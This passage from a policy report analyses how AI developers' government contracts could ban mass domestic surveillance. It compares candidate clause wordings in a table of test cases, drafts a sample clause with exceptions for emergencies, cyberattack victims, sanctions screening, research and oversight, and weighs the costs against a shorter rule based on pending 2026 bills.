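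The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* criticises Microsoft's inquiry for never examining the data. That restraint is defensible, because a cloud provider that searched customers' files for wrongdoing would also be carrying out a kind of surveillance, and hospitals, newspapers and human rights groups store files on Azure too. But it left Microsoft dependent on journalists to discover a project that had reportedly been running since 2022.

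The business records helped partly because phone recordings take up so much space. If a developer's model wrote a million 300-word profiles, the developer would be looking for about 2 gigabytes of text, which would fit on a phone. The developer's billing records would show heavy use, but that has many innocent explanations.

Microsoft has since promised to review national security contracts more strictly before signing them and to let employees report concerns anonymously. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that the company also plans to change how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. An AI developer could set up a similar reporting channel cheaply, though an employee who learned of a breach through classified work would need a legal way to use it.

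### Is the supplier itself a risk?

The government objects to these controls because a company able to change or withdraw a model could do so when the military needs it most. If one Pentagon office profiled protesters while another used the same service to help protect ships from attack, suspending the whole contract over the profiles could endanger sailors. A careless classifier update that blocked requests about weapons could do similar harm, as could a hacker who broke into the developer's systems. An administration statement that Laperruque quotes accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

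Replacing a model takes time. Before the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, ASIS International reported that removing Claude would probably take at least three months, because staff would have to rework the data they fed into it and check that the replacement models worked as expected. Unit 8200 apparently had a backup ready, but an agency that had built its daily work around one model might not have one.

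Berger welcomes technology companies as a check on surveillance but shares part of this concern. He argues that companies should be extremely cautious about cutting off a security agency that relies on their servers. He also argues that agencies may stop relying on private companies if cut-offs become common. The agencies might then do the same surveillance on their own machines, where no supplier would notice it.

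Anthropic told the court that it lacked this power over deployed models and that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. Testing gives the Pentagon some protection against a harmful change, although it may not reveal how a model will behave in every situation. It doesn't protect the Pentagon if the company refuses to supply the next version. The appeals court still treated Anthropic's influence over its models as part of the security risk when it upheld the Pentagon's designation in September.

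The government's argument is much stronger against letting a developer switch a model off than against letting it see what the model does. The two powers can be separated. A developer or an outside auditor could receive a copy of the logs without being able to alter the model, and the Pentagon could test each update before accepting it. The agency's remaining objection would be secrecy, because the logs would reveal what its analysts were working on.

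## What would a workable clause say, and what would it cost?

None of the five candidate wordings gave a good result in every test case. In the table below, a contract exception could reverse any "Forbids" result under the listed-practices ban, and a court order naming the person could do the same under the authorisation-based ban.

| Test case | Lawful-use standard | Law-anchored ban | Listed-practices ban | Function-based ban | Authorisation-based ban |
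|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indexing an unopened feed of foreign calls | Permits | Cannot tell | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Translating the email of 1,000 foreign targets | Permits | Probably permits | Forbids | Permits | Forbids for emails with identifiable Americans |
| Finding everything a journalist wrote to foreign contacts | Permits if the search meets the FBI's rules | Cannot tell | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |
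| Listing the people in the US who appear in a hacker's messages | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Profiling 4,000 protesters | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Profiling one citizen | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |
| Profiling 5 million citizens | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Profiling 5 million visa holders | Cannot tell | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |

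The two wordings that depend on surveillance law don't clearly forbid anything in the table, even profiles of 5 million people. The listed-practices and authorisation-based bans forbid so much that an intelligence agency would want exceptions before it signed. The function-based ban comes closest to separating mass surveillance from ordinary intelligence work, but it lets an agency search for a single journalist. A better clause could limit scale as the function-based ban does and require a court order for the most private information about any one person.

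### A sample clause

The clause below is this report's own draft. It is meant for contracts with government agencies and their contractors, so it wouldn't affect a political campaign or a newspaper.

1. Covered act: The customer may not use the model to find, identify, track, link, score, rank or profile protected people, or to summarise or infer information about them as individuals, except as this clause allows.
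2. Protected people: The clause protects US persons anywhere, and anyone who is in the United States now or was there when the information was created.
3. Data: The clause applies to data from any source, including intercepted messages, bought records, public posts and data that the customer already holds.
4. Scale: In one project, the customer may use the model on up to 50 protected people a year if an employee has written down a reason specific to each person. For anyone's private messages or location history, the customer also needs a court order that names that person. People named in a court order don't count towards the 50.
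5. Intent: The clause applies if the customer knows or should know that the work will produce information about protected people, even if it collected the data for another purpose. If such information appears unexpectedly, the customer may not use it.
6. Permitted uses: The limits on scale don't apply when the customer translates or transcribes messages, masks names, deletes protected people's data, produces statistics that identify nobody, or works on someone who has consented.
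7. Record: Before a project starts, the customer must record its purpose, data sources, legal authority and expected number of protected people. It must also name an official who is responsible for the work, including anything an AI agent does.
8. Changes in the law: If the law becomes less strict, the clause stays the same. If the law becomes stricter, the customer must follow the stricter rule as well. The clause overrides any term that allows all lawful uses.

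The list of covered acts avoids "surveillance", "collection" and "query" because agencies already have their own definitions of those words. The closest published model is the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June. The bill would stop the Pentagon from using AI to query or analyse information about a US person in the United States for certain purposes, such as mapping their contacts, giving them a risk score or keeping a dossier on them. An amendment drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) instead describes AI surveillance as activities that "implicate the Fourth Amendment or applicable Federal privacy law". A developer that copied that phrase would again have to argue about whether buying location data implicates either.

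Two proposals to redefine "query" helped with the clause's verbs. Elizabeth Goitein's proposal in The American Prospect might miss a summary that describes every correspondent by default, but the U.S. Senate's *Security And Freedom Enhancement Act of 2026* (S. 3893, or the SAFE Act) would probably cover it. The bill, from Senator Mike Lee and three colleagues, defines a query as any manual or automated technique for detecting or retrieving information, even within the results of an earlier search. A query needs special protection if the analyst has specific reason to believe it will turn up information about an American. The bill exempts "manual observation of retrieved information", so an analyst could read through the results without running a new query, but having a model sort them by person would probably count as one.

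The definition of protected people also follows the SAFE Act. A foreign student who wrote emails in Ohio and then moved home would still be protected when an agency searched those emails. Gillibrand's bill protects only US persons who are in the United States, which leaves out both the student and the nurse visiting Istanbul.

The data rule resembles one in Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, which applies "regardless of the origin of the data used". Gillibrand's bill has an extra rule for public, purchased and leaked data, but that rule applies only if the Pentagon's "primary purpose" is to get around other legal protections, which a developer would find hard to prove. The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, as summarized by Senator Lee's office, takes a broader approach to intercepted messages by extending the same warrant rule to foreign intelligence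 gathered outside FISA.

The limit of 50 is a judgement, and a different number could be reasonable. An employee has to write each reason because a model could produce plausible reasons for millions of people. The SAFE Act requires FBI staff to justify each search separately, even when they run several together. It also bars officials from opening an American's messages after such a search unless they have a court order or an exception applies. The sample clause requires a court order for location history too, because location history can reveal as much as messages.

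The intent rule replaces "intentionally" and "deliberate" in OpenAI's contract. "Should know" stops an agency from avoiding the clause by not checking whose messages it has. Commentators have also suggested that OpenAI define "tracking" and "monitoring" and replace "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit" with a direct prohibition. The sample clause uses "may not" to make its prohibition direct.

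The permitted uses in this first draft are tasks that either protect Americans' privacy or don't single anyone out. Translation is a compromise. It can still expose the nurse's emails, but without it the agency couldn't use the model on most foreign messages.

The clause would name an official who is responsible when an AI agent runs hundreds of searches on its own. The idea comes from U.S. Senator Ron Wyden's bill *S. 4738* (2026), which would attribute an automated search to the employee who was its "proximate cause".

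The last rule gives people the benefit of stricter laws without letting the government loosen the contract by changing its own policies. It also determines which term applies if two conflict. Astral Codex Ten warned that the later limits in OpenAI's contract might not override its opening permission for "all lawful purposes".

### Where the draft blocks too much

The draft would stop some work that most people would want the government to do. Suppose hackers take over 20,000 customers' computers through a US internet provider, and the FBI wants to use a model to work out whom to warn. The draft forbids this because it involves more than 50 people and the FBI doesn't have a court order for each of them.

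The bills offer three possible exceptions. The SAFE Act would let officials read messages for the "sole purpose" of identifying a potential victim or someone whose computer the hackers secretly used. Wyden's bill has a broader exception for "defensive cybersecurity purposes," which could cover watching a network for months. Gillibrand's bill mainly protects the Pentagon's networks and infrastructure, so it might not help a civilian internet provider's customers. The SAFE Act's exception best fits a clause about mass surveillance. If one customer turned out to be working with the hackers, the FBI could get a court order for that person.

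Suppose a ten-year-old disappears from a park. Both the SAFE Act and Wyden's bill would allow consent on behalf of someone who can't give it, so the parents could consent to a search of the child's phone. But investigators might also need to know which of 3,000 phones near the park left at the same time as the child's. The draft clause would require an order naming each phone's owner, which investigators couldn't get when they don't know who took the child.

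The emergency exception in Wyden's bill could be adapted, although it applies only to Section 702 data. An official could read the information if someone faced an imminent threat of death or serious injury and there wasn't time to get an order. The official would have to report this to the FISA court within seven days, and the court would then have seven days to decide whether the emergency was real. If it wasn't, the government generally couldn't use what it had learned. The SAFE Act's emergency rule wouldn't work as well, because officials would need an emergency surveillance authorisation for the person they were searching for before they could read the results, and they might not have identified that person.

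Sanctions screening raises a different problem. Suppose the Treasury uses a model to compare the names on a million government payments with the public list of people and companies under US sanctions. The model has to process every name, even if it finds only a few matches. Many matches will be wrong because people share names, and the Treasury needs to check those too.

The clause can allow screening people against a list if the model returns only possible matches and the agency keeps nothing about anyone else. The list must also be public and have a basis in law. Otherwise an agency could put 10,000 campaigners on a secret list and describe the search for them as screening.

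Research on public posts is harder to define. Suppose a health agency wants to know which rumours about a vaccine are spreading and asks a model to sort 200,000 posts by topic. The draft allows statistics, but to produce them the model may first have to infer what each author believes.

An exception could allow that step if the agency sees only results about large groups. It should also forbid using the model to identify authors, because Lermen and colleagues found that models can often do this even after names are removed. A minimum group size of 1,000 would stop the agency from reporting on the opinions of a 300-member mosque, even if the report named no one.

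Finally, suppose an inspector general wants to use a model to check all 7,413 US-person search terms that the FBI used in 2025. The inspector has to see whom agents searched for and sometimes what they read. A clause that blocked this would protect any agents who had misused the system.

Wyden's bill exempts oversight required by other laws from its rule that every search needs a foreign intelligence purpose. It doesn't clearly exempt that oversight from its separate warrant rule, which could restrict an inspector's access to messages. The sample clause needs to let inspectors read messages without meeting such a warrant rule, but bar them from passing on what they learn about the people whose messages they read.

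### The revised permitted uses

These five exceptions would be added to the permitted uses:

- Cyberattack victims: The customer may identify and warn people whose devices or accounts hackers have attacked or used without their knowledge.
- Emergencies: The customer may act to prevent an imminent death or serious injury if it can't get a court order in time. It must explain the emergency to an independent reviewer within seven days, and may not use the results further if the reviewer disagrees.
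- Public lists: The customer may compare names with a published list that has a basis in law, and check whether a match is correct. It may not keep information about people who don't match.
- Research: The customer may analyse public posts if it reports results only for groups of at least 1,000 people and doesn't try to identify the authors.
- Oversight: Inspectors, auditors, courts and congressional overseers may check whether an agency followed the rules. They may use what they find only to deal with violations.

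A customer may not use the results of any of these for a different purpose.

Under the last sentence, the NSA could use the model to search the hacker's 5,000 messages for likely victims in the United States, then warn them. If the target were a foreign politician, the NSA couldn't use the exception to list the journalists and campaigners the politician wrote to. The developer would need the project's record to tell the two requests apart.

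The revised clause would also allow the agency to translate the email of 1,000 targets. It would forbid searching for the journalist's messages without a court order, indexing the unopened phone calls, and creating any of the profiles in the table. A judge could still approve work on 200 suspected members of a spy ring, because people named in court orders don't count towards the limit.

### What strict wording would cost

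The most obvious cost is lost business. Hegseth's January memo requires AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use", and the sample clause forbids some uses that may be lawful. The Pentagon did accept OpenAI's March additions, but they leave its lawyers more room than the sample clause would to argue that a use is allowed. A developer that insisted on the clause could lose more than one contract, as Anthropic's dispute showed, especially if other government contractors decided its products were too risky to use.

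The written reasons would take relatively little time for targeted work. If each took ten minutes, staff would spend about 1,240 hours on all 7,413 of the FBI's search terms from 2025, less than one person's working year. The FBI already has to write reasons for these searches, so the extra work would be smaller. Writing reasons for 5 million people would take more than 400 employees a full year, even without the limit of 50.

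Requiring a court order could cause longer delays, since agencies often search before they have enough evidence to get one. An analyst would have to find that evidence elsewhere or do the work without the model, and the agency might miss a threat that didn't look like an emergency at the time.

High-level approval would also slow the work down. Gillibrand's bill would require an official at under secretary level or above to approve the first operational use of each type of AI analysis of people in the country. The Pentagon would usually have to notify Congress 15 days beforehand, but in extraordinary circumstances could do so up to 48 hours afterwards. The sample clause requires only a project record, which is quicker but gives less assurance that a senior official has considered the work.

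The exceptions will cause disputes too. An agency could describe the protesters' phones as potential targets of hackers, or split a project into ten so that it could profile 500 people. Many disagreements will be honest, such as those over whether a threat is "imminent". Astral Codex Ten asks who would decide if OpenAI and the Pentagon disagreed about whether a use was lawful, and the sample clause needs an answer to the same question. The contract could name a reviewer with security clearance whom both sides accept, and let the developer suspend only the disputed project while the reviewer decides. Without an agreed right to suspend, a developer might decide not to stop work, because it could owe damages if it stopped and then lost in court.

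The project records would also create a privacy risk, because they would include people's names and why the government was interested in them. A leak could harm people who had done nothing wrong. The agency should keep these details on its own secure network and delete them once the audit period ends.

The hardest drawback to avoid is that the clause may not stop the surveillance, because an agency can take its work to a supplier with fewer limits or run a model on its own machines. The protesters would then be no better off, and the developer would have lost both the contract and any chance of noticing the profiling. The clause could still help if other models were worse at the work or took months to install, because the delay would give lawyers, inspectors or journalists more time to discover the profiling.

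A law could largely solve this problem by restricting the Pentagon directly, whichever supplier it used. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate draft's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills, and that the House committee's draft gives the Pentagon more discretion over military AI in general. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only got through committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). If a strong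 ban became law, the Pentagon would have to follow it even under a contract for "any lawful use". The ban still wouldn't cover the FBI or ICE, because these provisions concern the Pentagon.

### The case for a shorter rule

A developer could avoid much of this detail by copying the main sentence of Slotkin's bill. It forbids the Pentagon to use AI to monitor, track, profile or target people or groups in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis". Under that rule, the agency couldn't profile 4,000 people just because they went to the same march, and would need a specific reason to profile even one of them.

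Supporters of a short rule can point out that even after Congress defined "query" in 2018, the FBI went on using its participants filter for years without treating that as a query. A long, detailed clause could likewise lead lawyers to look for an exception that fits instead of asking whether the agency should be watching these people. A fixed limit of 50 could also encourage agencies to design projects that cover 49. A short rule is easier for analysts to remember, and it can apply to techniques that nobody had thought of when the contract was signed.

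A short rule would also avoid some of the draft's mistakes. The first version of the sample clause blocked the search for a missing child because its author had left out an exception for emergencies. A sensible person applying a short rule would probably have allowed the search without one.

The difficulty is deciding whose judgement counts. An agency could say that Executive Order 12333 gives it a "legal basis", and the developer could reply that the order doesn't give it an individual one. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary from the Office of Senator Slotkin, describes the ban as reinforcing "existing protections", so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids nothing new. A vague rule also strengthens the Pentagon's complaint that it can't plan operations around a supplier's changing opinions.

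The better choice depends partly on how much the developer can see. On an ordinary cloud service, its staff can see how a customer uses the model and apply a short rule case by case. On a classified network, the agency may be the only one able to judge its own work, so the developer has more reason to settle the details before signing. A contract could include both, with Slotkin's sentence as the main rule and the longer clause explaining how to apply it. If a use met every detailed condition but had no individual reason behind it, the short rule would still forbid it, except where the contract expressly allowed work such as warning victims.
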